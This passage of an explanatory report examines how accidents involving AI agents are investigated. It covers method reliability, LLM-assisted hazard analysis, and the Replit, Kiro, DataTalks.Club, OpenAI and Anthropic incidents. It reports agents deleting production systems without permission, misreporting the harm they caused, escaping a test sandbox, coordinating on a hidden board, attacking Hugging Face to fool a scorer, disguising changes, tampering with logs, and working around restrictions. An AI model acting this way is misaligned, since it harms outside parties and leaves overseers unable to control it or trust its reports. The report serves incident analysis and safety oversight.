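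Real investigations could be even less consistent. The participants were given the contributing factors and, for CAST, the control structure. The researchers acknowledge that scores would have been lower if people had drawn their own control structures, and they suggest that supplying one may partly explain why CAST scored higher. In the PocketOS case, the structure had to be drawn from published accounts, and another analyst might have divided it differently, for instance by giving Anthropic its own row. But most participants were new to the methods, and a team with a week to discuss a case might be more consistent than individuals working alone for an hour.

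Analysts also seem to agree less about factors higher up the organisation. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a healthcare study in which three teams drew AcciMaps of the same case and found 15, 21 and 31 links. The teams were more consistent about the people and processes directly involved than about organisational factors, which are the main reason for using AcciMap instead of a simpler method.

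### Checking against an expert

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier test of the same three methods, which compared practitioners' analyses with an expert analysis. All three methods achieved similar, moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. In a comparable test, STPA, the method for finding hazards in advance, identified more risks than two other methods, but its reliability and validity were also weak to moderate.

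An expert reference is a judgement, so a "false alarm" may be something the expert missed. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon asked a specialist to look at the risks that participants had named but that were missing from the reference, and some appeared credible. Individual participants scored poorly in that test, but their pooled answers scored much better.

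*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns against simply combining several analyses, because "aggregating noise produces more of it". Suppose, using invented figures, that a system has ten real hazards and each of three analysts independently finds six of them, along with four mistaken ones. Together they will find about nine of the real hazards, but their list may also contain twelve mistaken ones. Accepting more mistakes in order to miss fewer hazards is reasonable before an accident, when a mistaken hazard leads to a short discussion and a missed one could lead to the loss of a database. It is less attractive after an accident, especially if each finding leads to an expensive repair.

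Reliability is only one reason to choose a method. In the Sewol comparison, the STAMP analyses produced a wider range of recommendations across several levels, while the AcciMap analyses concentrated on the system as a whole. Each method had only two analyses, so this difference could come from the analysts, and the 2017 version did find that recommendations reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge. *Models and methods for collision analysis* compared eight methods on the Uber accident by theoretical and practical criteria and recommended AcciMap, the least consistent of the three in the workshop test. There is little evidence on how long each method takes, and the one-hour analyses do not add any because the researchers set that limit.

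### Language models as analysts

STPA is tedious, which is much of the appeal of giving it to a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that divides the work between a model and ordinary software. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The software then creates a blank for every combination of controller, control action and form of unsafe action, and the model must fill each blank or explain why it does not apply. This stops the model from skipping a combination, such as a control action that comes too late. The model can still leave out a controller, however, and the software creates no blanks for a controller that is not in the control structure.

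The researchers ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, with the same instructions each time. GPT-4o produced 45 unsafe control actions per system on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Much of the difference probably comes from the control structures, since every extra control action adds four blanks to fill in. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more thorough. Most models' totals changed little on repeated runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same number every time.

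That consistency is weak evidence that the findings are valid, because a model can overlook the same hazard on every run. Comparing several models helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found. Comparing models also raises the counting problem from the Sewol study. An early version of the tool matched findings by their labels and reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. Matching by meaning gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than matching by shared words.

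*Who Analyses the Analyser?* also reports a kappa of 0.39 for agreement between two automatic graders, a keyword search and another language model, on whether an analysis covered certain principles. This figure does not measure agreement between the tool and a person. No safety engineer independently scored the same analyses, and the researchers call this the most important check still missing.

In *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) compared a model's work with a human investigation. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, to analyse British Airways flight 5390, which lost a cockpit windscreen in 1990 because a maintenance worker had fitted the wrong bolts. They used nine steps from the CAST handbook as prompts and checked the answers against the official report and a television documentary.

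The analysts accepted the model's answer unchanged for only one step, the safety constraints. They supplemented its answers for seven others and drew the control structure themselves. The model's first attempt at a control structure covered only the maintenance staff and their procedures. The model later left out air traffic control, and then placed it under the flight crew's command. It also gave a part number that differed from the official one. Its AcciMap was acceptable as text but superficial as a diagram.

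Even the answer that Fowler and colleagues accepted is doubtful. One of the 13 "constraints" is periodic refresher training, which is a remedy, whereas a constraint in Leveson's sense states what must never happen, such as an aircraft returning to service with the wrong bolts in its windscreen. The researchers calculated no agreement score. They also point out that the accident is widely described online, so the model may have been repeating the published findings. The test therefore cannot show how the model would handle an accident that nobody has yet explained.

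### Judgement that others can check

Defenders of these methods can reply that an analysis is supposed to make someone's judgement open to inspection, and that two good analysts need not produce the same analysis. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* partly supports this view, noting that reliability and validity tests suit methods that measure a single variable better than methods that model interactions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies a similar idea to software. Its tool cannot guarantee identical output, so it records the model, the settings and a digital fingerprint of every prompt and response.

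This is a good answer when one organisation wants to repair one system. Two analysts of the PocketOS accident might disagree about whether the token or the missing confirmation mattered more, but both would probably recommend a backup stored elsewhere. An engineer who doubts a finding can check the reasoning against Railway's documentation.

A record of the analyst's reasoning does not adequately address disagreement between analysts when someone adds up findings from many accidents, or when money or blame depends on the result. If half of the analysts would have filed a case under a different category, a chart of the most common causes partly reflects who did the filing. An insurer that refuses a claim because of "inadequate supervision" needs some assurance that another analyst would have reached the same finding. A record also cannot reveal a factor that nobody considered, and a fingerprint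 proves only that the text has not changed.

None of the accidents in these tests involved an LLM agent. Uber's car is the closest case, but its software did not take written instructions or choose among tools. Agents give analysts new things to disagree about, such as where an agent's own mistake belongs in HFACS. Detailed run records might improve agreement about what happened, though not necessarily about why it mattered. After its next accident, a firm can get a rough idea of how much its analysts disagree by having two people list the contributing factors separately. They can then compare lists and start with the factors that only one of them found.

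## What companies' own accounts of single accidents show

The analysts in those tests were given the facts. After a real accident with an agent, the facts usually come from someone involved, such as the company that runs the agent, its vendor, a customer who lost data or an employee talking to a reporter. These sources know things outsiders cannot find out, but most also have a stake in who gets blamed.

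Published accounts also contain plain mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to check 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could open for each. They corrected 76 of the records, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Another two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

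### Two deletions, and who took the blame

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, learned of the deletion only afterwards. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agent had a task that seemed to need a change to the database, working credentials for the production system, and a standing rule against changes that existed only as text.

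Two accounts of the deletion came from Replit's side. One was the agent's own, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, quote: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". The other came from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who wrote on X that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database". The agent's version is about disobedience and suggests stricter instructions. Masad's is about a missing boundary between two environments, and Replit's response was to start separating development databases from production ones automatically. That change protects customers even if the agent ignores the next freeze. (Wang, Alam and colleagues later rebuilt the accident to test whether the shared database mattered.)

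The agent's confession is weak evidence. Woznicki reports in *Yes, I deleted the entire database without permission* that the same agent gave false information about recovering the data. In tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 runs, and in 77 of them it omitted or denied the harm in its final message. An investigator needs the log of commands whether or not the agent admits the damage.

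In a 2026 account titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Alexey Grigorev admitted his part in an accident at DataTalks.Club, the community he founded to teach data engineering. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had run the command "terraform destroy", which removed the site's production systems. Terraform is a program that sets up servers and databases in the cloud and keeps a list, the state file, of everything it manages. The command deletes everything on that list, so if the list is out of date or covers more than the user has in mind, a command meant to remove unneeded systems can take down a live site.

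Grigorev's title has "I" as its subject. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* refers to what appears to be the same event as "Claude deleting a developer's entire production setup". Both descriptions can be accurate, but readers who see only the first will probably look for the remedy in a different place from readers who see only the second.

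### The dispute over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter because Amazon had never published its internal report. One of them said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper wrote that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

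Amazon replied in a public post that the event was brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. It attributed the interruption to "user error", meaning a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to an account). The post does not mention Kiro's decision.

Amazon has a serious argument that human decisions caused the December incident. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes a statement that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Anyone with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by typing a command, running a script or using another company's tool. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless its users configure it otherwise.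 So somebody had set the permissions too wide, and somebody had either approved the action or configured Kiro not to ask. Correcting those decisions would also prevent the same accident when no AI is involved.

The reply is that the agent's choice was also a cause, because the wide role made the deletion possible but doesn't explain why it happened. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error but points out that the agent made this one. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose a drastic way to fix a fault. An engineer with the same role might have chosen a smaller repair or asked a colleague first.

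To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a cloud company carries out 5,000 repairs a year from accounts that can delete a live environment. Engineers wrongly delete one once in 10,000 repairs, and agents once in 500. The company can expect one such outage every two years if engineers do all the work, and ten a year if agents do. If it narrows the permissions on 99% of those accounts, it can expect an outage about once in 200 years with engineers and about once in ten years with agents. Narrowing permissions makes outages a hundred times rarer in both cases, but an agent is still twenty times as likely as an engineer to cause one when using an account that was missed.

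Amazon's remark that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action" is therefore true, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how likely the issue is with each. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports a more relevant statement from Amazon, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If they are not, the two error rates in the example should be about equal and Amazon's reading is the better one. Amazon's post gives no figures that would let anyone check this.

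### Two readings, two sets of repairs

If the fault lay in the role, the company can repair it without knowing how the model behaves. It can remove permissions that a job does not need, give agents their own logins, and require a second person's approval before anyone gets into a production system. If the fault lay in the agent's choice, the company should block deletions by agents even where the role allows them, or have a person approve the specific plan. It should also measure how often the agent chooses deletion to fix a small problem, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

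Amazon's post lists "mandatory peer review for production access" among the new safeguards. Whether this covers the second reading depends on whether the reviewer approves only the access or each change made with it. For example, a colleague might approve an engineer's access for a small bug fix, and twenty minutes later the agent working under that access might decide to rebuild the environment. If the colleague approved only the access, the service goes down even though the review was done as planned. The colleague has a chance to stop the rebuild if each change needs approval. Amazon does not explain in the post which kind of review it introduced.

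It is also unclear what review existed before the incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a two-person sign-off required for production changes, while The Decoder reports that peer review was not mandatory until afterwards. The first account would be a reason to worry about the model, and the second a reason to worry about the company's procedures. Amazon's list makes The Decoder's version more likely, since a company has no need to introduce a review that it already enforces. Perhaps two people normally signed off on changes by custom, but the software did not require it.

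It makes sense to fix the permissions first, because that works whether or not the agent's choice contributed to the accident. But Amazon's evidence doesn't support its claim of "not AI". Under the aviation definition, the role's permissions and the agent's choice can both be contributing factors. A company that accepts only the permissions as a factor has no reason to test whether the agent's choice was one too.

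### A season of television

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The news service Omni picked up the story that morning. The text of *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) attributes the claim to *Aftonbladet*'s sources, but the headline states as fact that an AI agent had deleted the season.

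The broadcaster, TV4, changed its position several times that day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first confirmed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently, and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its inquiry had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. The raw footage had survived, but editors had to cut the whole season again, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

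TV4's finding should replace the first report, as it does in Priestley (2026), *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. A named organisation with access to the people involved is a better source than anonymous ones who have shown no evidence. But TV4 has not published its inquiry, and its statements do not all rule out the same thing. Denying that an agent "acted independently" leaves open the possibility that an employee told an agent to clear some space, and "human error" could describe what that employee did. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* concluded that Lindqvist had stopped short of ruling out AI entirely, but TV4's final statement does rule it out. A log showing which account and program sent the deletion would probably settle the question.

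Mastiff can repair the backup before it knows what removed the files. A working backup would have reduced the loss to a short delay, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to other companies. If they classify the case as a deletion by an agent, they may restrict their agents and leave their own backups untested.

### Advice that a person carried out

In a case at Meta, reported in March 2026, data was exposed after staff acted on an internal agent's advice. KultureGeek's *The Challenge*, an article about the Swedish series, mentions in one unsourced sentence that an agent caused a security incident by giving a wrong instruction. That is too little for an analysis, but the case is worth remembering because the harm came about through people following the agent's advice.

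At Replit and AWS the agent itself sent the harmful command, so a block on its tool calls could have stopped it. When an agent gives advice, a person takes the last step, using permissions they may properly hold, so taking production credentials away from the agent would not prevent the accident. "Human error" is an even easier verdict to reach here than in the Kiro case, and it is about as uninformative. An investigator would want to know how the advice looked on the screen, whether it seemed to come from a colleague or an official guide, and whether staff could check it quickly.

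| Case | Task, access and what people saw | Who gave the account, and what they blamed | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Development work during a code freeze, with production credentials; the customer learned of the deletion once it was complete | Replit's chief executive: an agent in development deleted production data | Replit began separating the two kinds of database |
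| Kiro, December 2025 | Resolving an issue under an engineer's overly broad role; engineers reportedly did not intervene | Amazon: a misconfigured role. Unnamed sources: the agent's decision, without oversight | Peer review for production access, among other safeguards |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Terraform commands, with the power to remove the live site | The founder: "I dropped" the database | A 10% higher cloud bill, according to the founder's title |
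| Meta, reported March 2026 | Advice to staff, who acted on it | KultureGeek, without a named source: a wrong instruction | Not stated |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Access to the server, according to anonymous sources; TV4 says no AI was involved | TV4: human error and a failed backup | Editors are recutting the season; no change to the backups announced |

### Knowing how it ended

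Hindsight bias can affect the people who write these accounts as well as the analysts who read them. One of the Financial Times' sources called the outages at AWS "entirely foreseeable". PocketOS's founder wrote in a post quoted by Euronews (2026) that systemic failures had made the deletion there "not only possible but inevitable". Both may have had good grounds for concern, but both made these statements after the accidents.

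Suppose, with invented numbers, that AWS engineers had let agents resolve 2,000 issues without supervision that autumn, and that 1,999 of the repairs went well. An engineer who did the same in December was following a practice with an excellent record. After the outage, people read about only the repair that failed, and leaving the agent unsupervised looks reckless. It may have been a bad decision, if the harm from one outage outweighs the time saved on all the other repairs. But that has to be judged from what the engineer could have known in early December, and the answer would be the same if the agent had happened to choose a less destructive repair.

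The same caution applies to the agent's choice. Deleting a cloud environment and rebuilding it is an ordinary repair when a stored configuration can recreate everything in a few minutes, but it looks absurd to a reader who already knows about the 13 hours. The analyst should ask what the files and error messages the agent had indicated about how long a rebuild would take, and whether they showed that customers were using the environment.

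A timeline helps if each entry includes only the information available to the person or program at that moment. Dated warnings help more. A Railway customer worried publicly about losing backups well before PocketOS lost its own, and that is better evidence that the problem was foreseeable than anything Crane wrote afterwards. The analyst should still find out how many similar warnings came to nothing, since people tend to seek out the one that turned out to be right.

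### What the author stands to gain

Amazon runs AWS, employs the engineer and sells Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that customers pay a monthly subscription for the agent and that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. Amazon therefore has an interest in calling the outage "user error", which protects the product. The same explanation would put the blame on customers if they had a similar accident while running Kiro themselves. The unnamed sources may have had motives too, since some employees doubted that the tools were fit for most of their work, and anyone who disliked the 80% target could use the outage to argue against it.

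Replit also sells its agent, yet its chief executive publicly said that the agent had deleted the data, possibly because the customer had already posted about it and could have quickly disproved a denial. Amazon's deletion happened inside the company, and outsiders heard about it only through leaks. A seller's account is therefore more reliable when someone outside the company has records of the same event.

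Statements that go against their author's interest, such as Grigorev's "I" or Masad's admission, deserve more trust, and so do repairs. Amazon denies that AI was to blame, but it added review by a second person for production access, which suggests that its engineers thought a single person, with or without an agent, had too much freedom there. Carefully worded denials deserve close reading. In its post, Amazon calls it "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS, but according to The Decoder, it told reporters that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true only if something did happen, in a system that customers do not use.

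### What one account can establish

A good account of one accident can show how it happened, for example that a freeze was only a written instruction and the agent's credentials still worked. It can also give the order of events, which in the Replit case shows that the customer had no chance to intervene. And it can describe the setting, such as a usage target or a missing review, which technical logs rarely record. These details are enough to start an analysis and often to make a first repair.

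Companies' accounts of single accidents do not show how often such accidents happen. The AWS outage became public because people talked to a newspaper, and Grigorev's because Grigorev chose to write about it. A company cannot use five such cases, or even fifty, to determine whether its agents are more dangerous than its engineers.

It is sometimes easier to tell whether the blamed cause mattered. Kiro's command would have failed without permission to delete an environment, so Amazon has good reason to name the role as a factor. The agent might still have looked for another way in, as the one at PocketOS did. The usage target may have encouraged engineers to leave the agent to work alone, but they may have done so anyway because they were busy. A single accident is not enough to tell which, because there is nothing to compare it with. For the same reason, it is not enough to tell whether the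 wording of a prompt, the version of a model or the agent's general tendency to make drastic repairs mattered.

Most reports also leave out the details needed for a comparison. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that reports seldom give the model and its version, the system prompt, the scaffold, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step. In a study of 695 incidents from two public databases, Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that reports rarely recorded approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently. Resolving the Kiro dispute depends on those facts. Amazon could settle much of it by publishing its internal report, along with how often its engineers delete a live environment by mistake and how often its agents do so on similar work with similar permissions.

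## Investigations inside AI companies, and who may carry them out

Amazon has kept its internal report on Kiro private. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report covering the whole of a much larger accident. It also let three outside researchers study some of the same records. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

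### Two months of warnings

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block such work for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found one another on an unapproved message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which reached parts of Hugging Face's production system and some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

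OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- **May:** An agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. More notes followed, and the service became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
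- **4 to 8 July:** The agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. Responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they replaced it and fixed the weakness. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new board.
- **11 to 13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face, which shut them out on the 13th.
- **16 to 21 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Another internal alert came on 19 July. On the 20th OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and on the 21st it told the public.

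OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in use a month before that. This information did not reach the people who handled the outage, who treated it as a security flaw in one service and repaired the flaw. The agents still had the same kinds of task and still tended to look for one another.

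The decision of 27 June looks bad now, but staff could easily have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI does not explain the advice, so this is only a guess.

The company also had software that reads agents' reasoning text for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on its staff's coding agents and not on research tests like this one. OpenAI states that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had received an alert on 27 June and the test went on. A new rule may therefore matter more than the software. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

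### Two explanations of the attack

The two reports cover different periods and answer different questions.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Spring to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Questions | What happened, why the safeguards failed and what will change | Which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they collaborated or hid anything, and whether the test contributed |
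| Evidence | Internal logs, training records and advice from the security firm CrowdStrike | About 1,300 run records, the message board and conversations with nine researchers |
| Control over the text | OpenAI's own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Left out | The exact prompt and almost all of the agents' own words | Training, safeguards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response |

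OpenAI and METR also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to test tasks. METR found that, within hours of meeting on the board, the agents could already generate a valid answer for any task. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their run records and reject any answer they had not obtained in the permitted way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting their answers.

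METR's explanation is better supported. It relies partly on reasoning text, which can mislead, but the order of events also supports it, because agents that already have the answers gain little by stealing them. In the terms of CAST, the agents had a wrong process model of their own test. Securing the solutions would not correct that, but telling agents accurately how the test scores them might, as might removing tasks that nobody can do. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) discusses METR's findings at length but still gives the older explanation, that the attack was an attempt to obtain the answers.

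Both reports attribute what happened to impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Part of this difference may arise because agents work longer on hard tasks and so have more chances to find the board. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often. A later section describes an experiment with agents and a shared board that can better separate these influences.

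OpenAI also had training evidence that METR's agreement did not cover. In one training task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface did not allow this. The agent went beyond its permitted tools to change the time and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over part of a training run that fed into the research model. The explanation therefore goes back before the test, to OpenAI unintentionally rewarding agents for getting round obstacles during training.

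METR's run records show that the agents' own scruples contributed little. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But a search of all the run records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI's plan includes training models to be more honest about their failures, but it does not mention a channel for agents to report that their task is impossible.

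The test conditions limit what other organisations can infer about their own agents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall by more than 99% when it ran with the scaffold and system prompt of OpenAI's commercial coding product. OpenAI measured this on its own product, but the result suggests that an office agent would be much less likely to behave this way.

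### Six days on site

OpenAI first invited the three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for two days at the end of July. They returned twice in August, for six days in total. They could study the run records only in OpenAI's offices, and they could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

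On their first two visits, the researchers received about 285 run records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and at first the researchers could trace only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the first set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

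Any investigator who receives a selection of records can use this check. At the wholesaler, the investigator would choose 100 changes in the accounting database that are attributed to the agent and look for the matching tool calls. If 30 have none, either the run records are incomplete or somebody else made those changes.

The fuller records changed the findings. Cotra told reporters that the team's view "changed in big ways" and that the team understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have lacked that explanation.

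Three people could not read more than a thousand extremely long run records, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk called the AI assistants "very credulous" because the reasoning of the agents they were studying often swayed them. In one example from METR, an agent disguised a harmful change as routine maintenance, and the assistant that summarised the episode did not make the deception clear. A second assistant then suggested that the first had overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. Some run records were also unreliable because agents had tampered with them.

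METR expects its report to contain errors nobody has caught. For example, the figure of 700 attackers comes from an AI classifier and is best treated as an estimate. Findings deserve more confidence where the researchers could themselves read the messages and reasoning to check them. Greenblatt jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", but METR points out that it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

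METR states that the text mentions everything OpenAI removed that was important to the conclusions. The removals include some information on how the research model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. In a footnote, the researchers say they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, an investigator who needs a company's goodwill for future investigations is in a weak position to press it.

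### What the accident models leave out

OpenAI's recommendations follow the logic of barriers, though it names no accident model. It recommends several independent controls for each security aim, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. It attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This explanation is close to Reason's Swiss cheese model.

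It is hard to accept that this combination of failures was rare. Agents used unapproved message boards in May, June and July, and OpenAI's own review found that the more serious kinds of unapproved communication rose sharply during training. Perrow's idea of a normal accident fits better, since the arrangement kept producing the same combination. The barriers may also have been less independent than they looked. The network limits, the choice of what to monitor and the advice of 27 June could all have reflected one assumption, that an agent in a test would keep to the test, which would make this a common cause failure.

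METR's report is closer to the third step of CAST, but it examines only the agents, not the people in charge of them. It explains well why an agent with an impossible task would join the others, and how hundreds of agents together achieved what one probably could not. OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope, so the report does not explain why people let the agents continue.

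As a result, nobody has published an account of the accident from the staff's point of view. OpenAI lists what responders did but not what they knew, how many other alerts they had that day or how stopping a test would have affected them. The HFACS categories for supervision and organisational influences would be nearly empty. The company says it is still reviewing these processes. In its plan, it promises to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

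State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, quoting press reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. According to the same reports, employees sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several fast tests at once. These claims come largely from unnamed people. An investigator with access to the staff could check them in a few days, beginning with whoever was on call on 27 June. The investigator could ask that person what the alert contained, whether similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and whether they could have stopped the test without asking anyone.

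### Anthropic's accounts of its own models

Anthropic has also investigated accidents in its tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

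Anthropic treated both the configuration mistake and the models' choices as contributing factors, which gave it a reason to fix both. Amazon, by contrast, blamed the configuration alone in the Kiro case. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers wanted, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

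A month later, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these actions, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm was slight, but the delay would have mattered a great deal if an officer had acted on the tip. After two months, a developer's logs may also be gone.

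OpenAI, too, learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after the victim announced it. Both cases suggest that developers should not count on noticing what their agents do to outsiders. Developers could cheaply add to their internal monitoring a contact address where people can report strange messages or visits from an agent, provided someone reads the reports.

### The case for investigators with legal powers

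Critics of the OpenAI inquiry mostly praise the researchers and object to the terms. Jackson and Ford write that OpenAI, which has its own financial and institutional interests, chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the inquiry arguably missed the most important part, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The compromise continued until 19 July, almost a week after the end of the period the inquiry covered. The advocacy group Public Citizen had already asked Congress to open an investigation, in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

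Critics usually have in mind as a model the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena call for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and work with outside experts such as METR. The statute published by govinfo allows the NTSB to hold hearings, take evidence under oath and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence. De Vries explains in *What Is the NTSB?* that the board cannot write rules or impose fines and is separate from the aviation regulator, whose decisions it may have to criticise.

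In the OpenAI inquiry, a board with these powers could have set the period itself, asked for all the run records on the first day and questioned the responders. It also wouldn't have needed to protect its chances of being invited back. Companies may object that such access would expose trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also have intellectual property to protect, and outsiders still inspect their systems.

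OpenAI replies that the collaboration sets an important precedent and that it will use what it learned to better support future independent investigations. It has a point, since no law required it to give anyone access. OpenAI (2026) had also announced in July that a safety committee of its board would oversee the internal review. But neither the reply nor the committee answers the objection that the next company may refuse access, or may offer only two days and no return visit.

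Legal powers do not guarantee candour either. The NTSB relies on manufacturers for technical knowledge. Boeing took part in its investigation of the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, but withheld a relevant study of vapour in the fuel tanks of military 747s. An AI board would depend on developers even more, because few outsiders know how the companies train their largest models.

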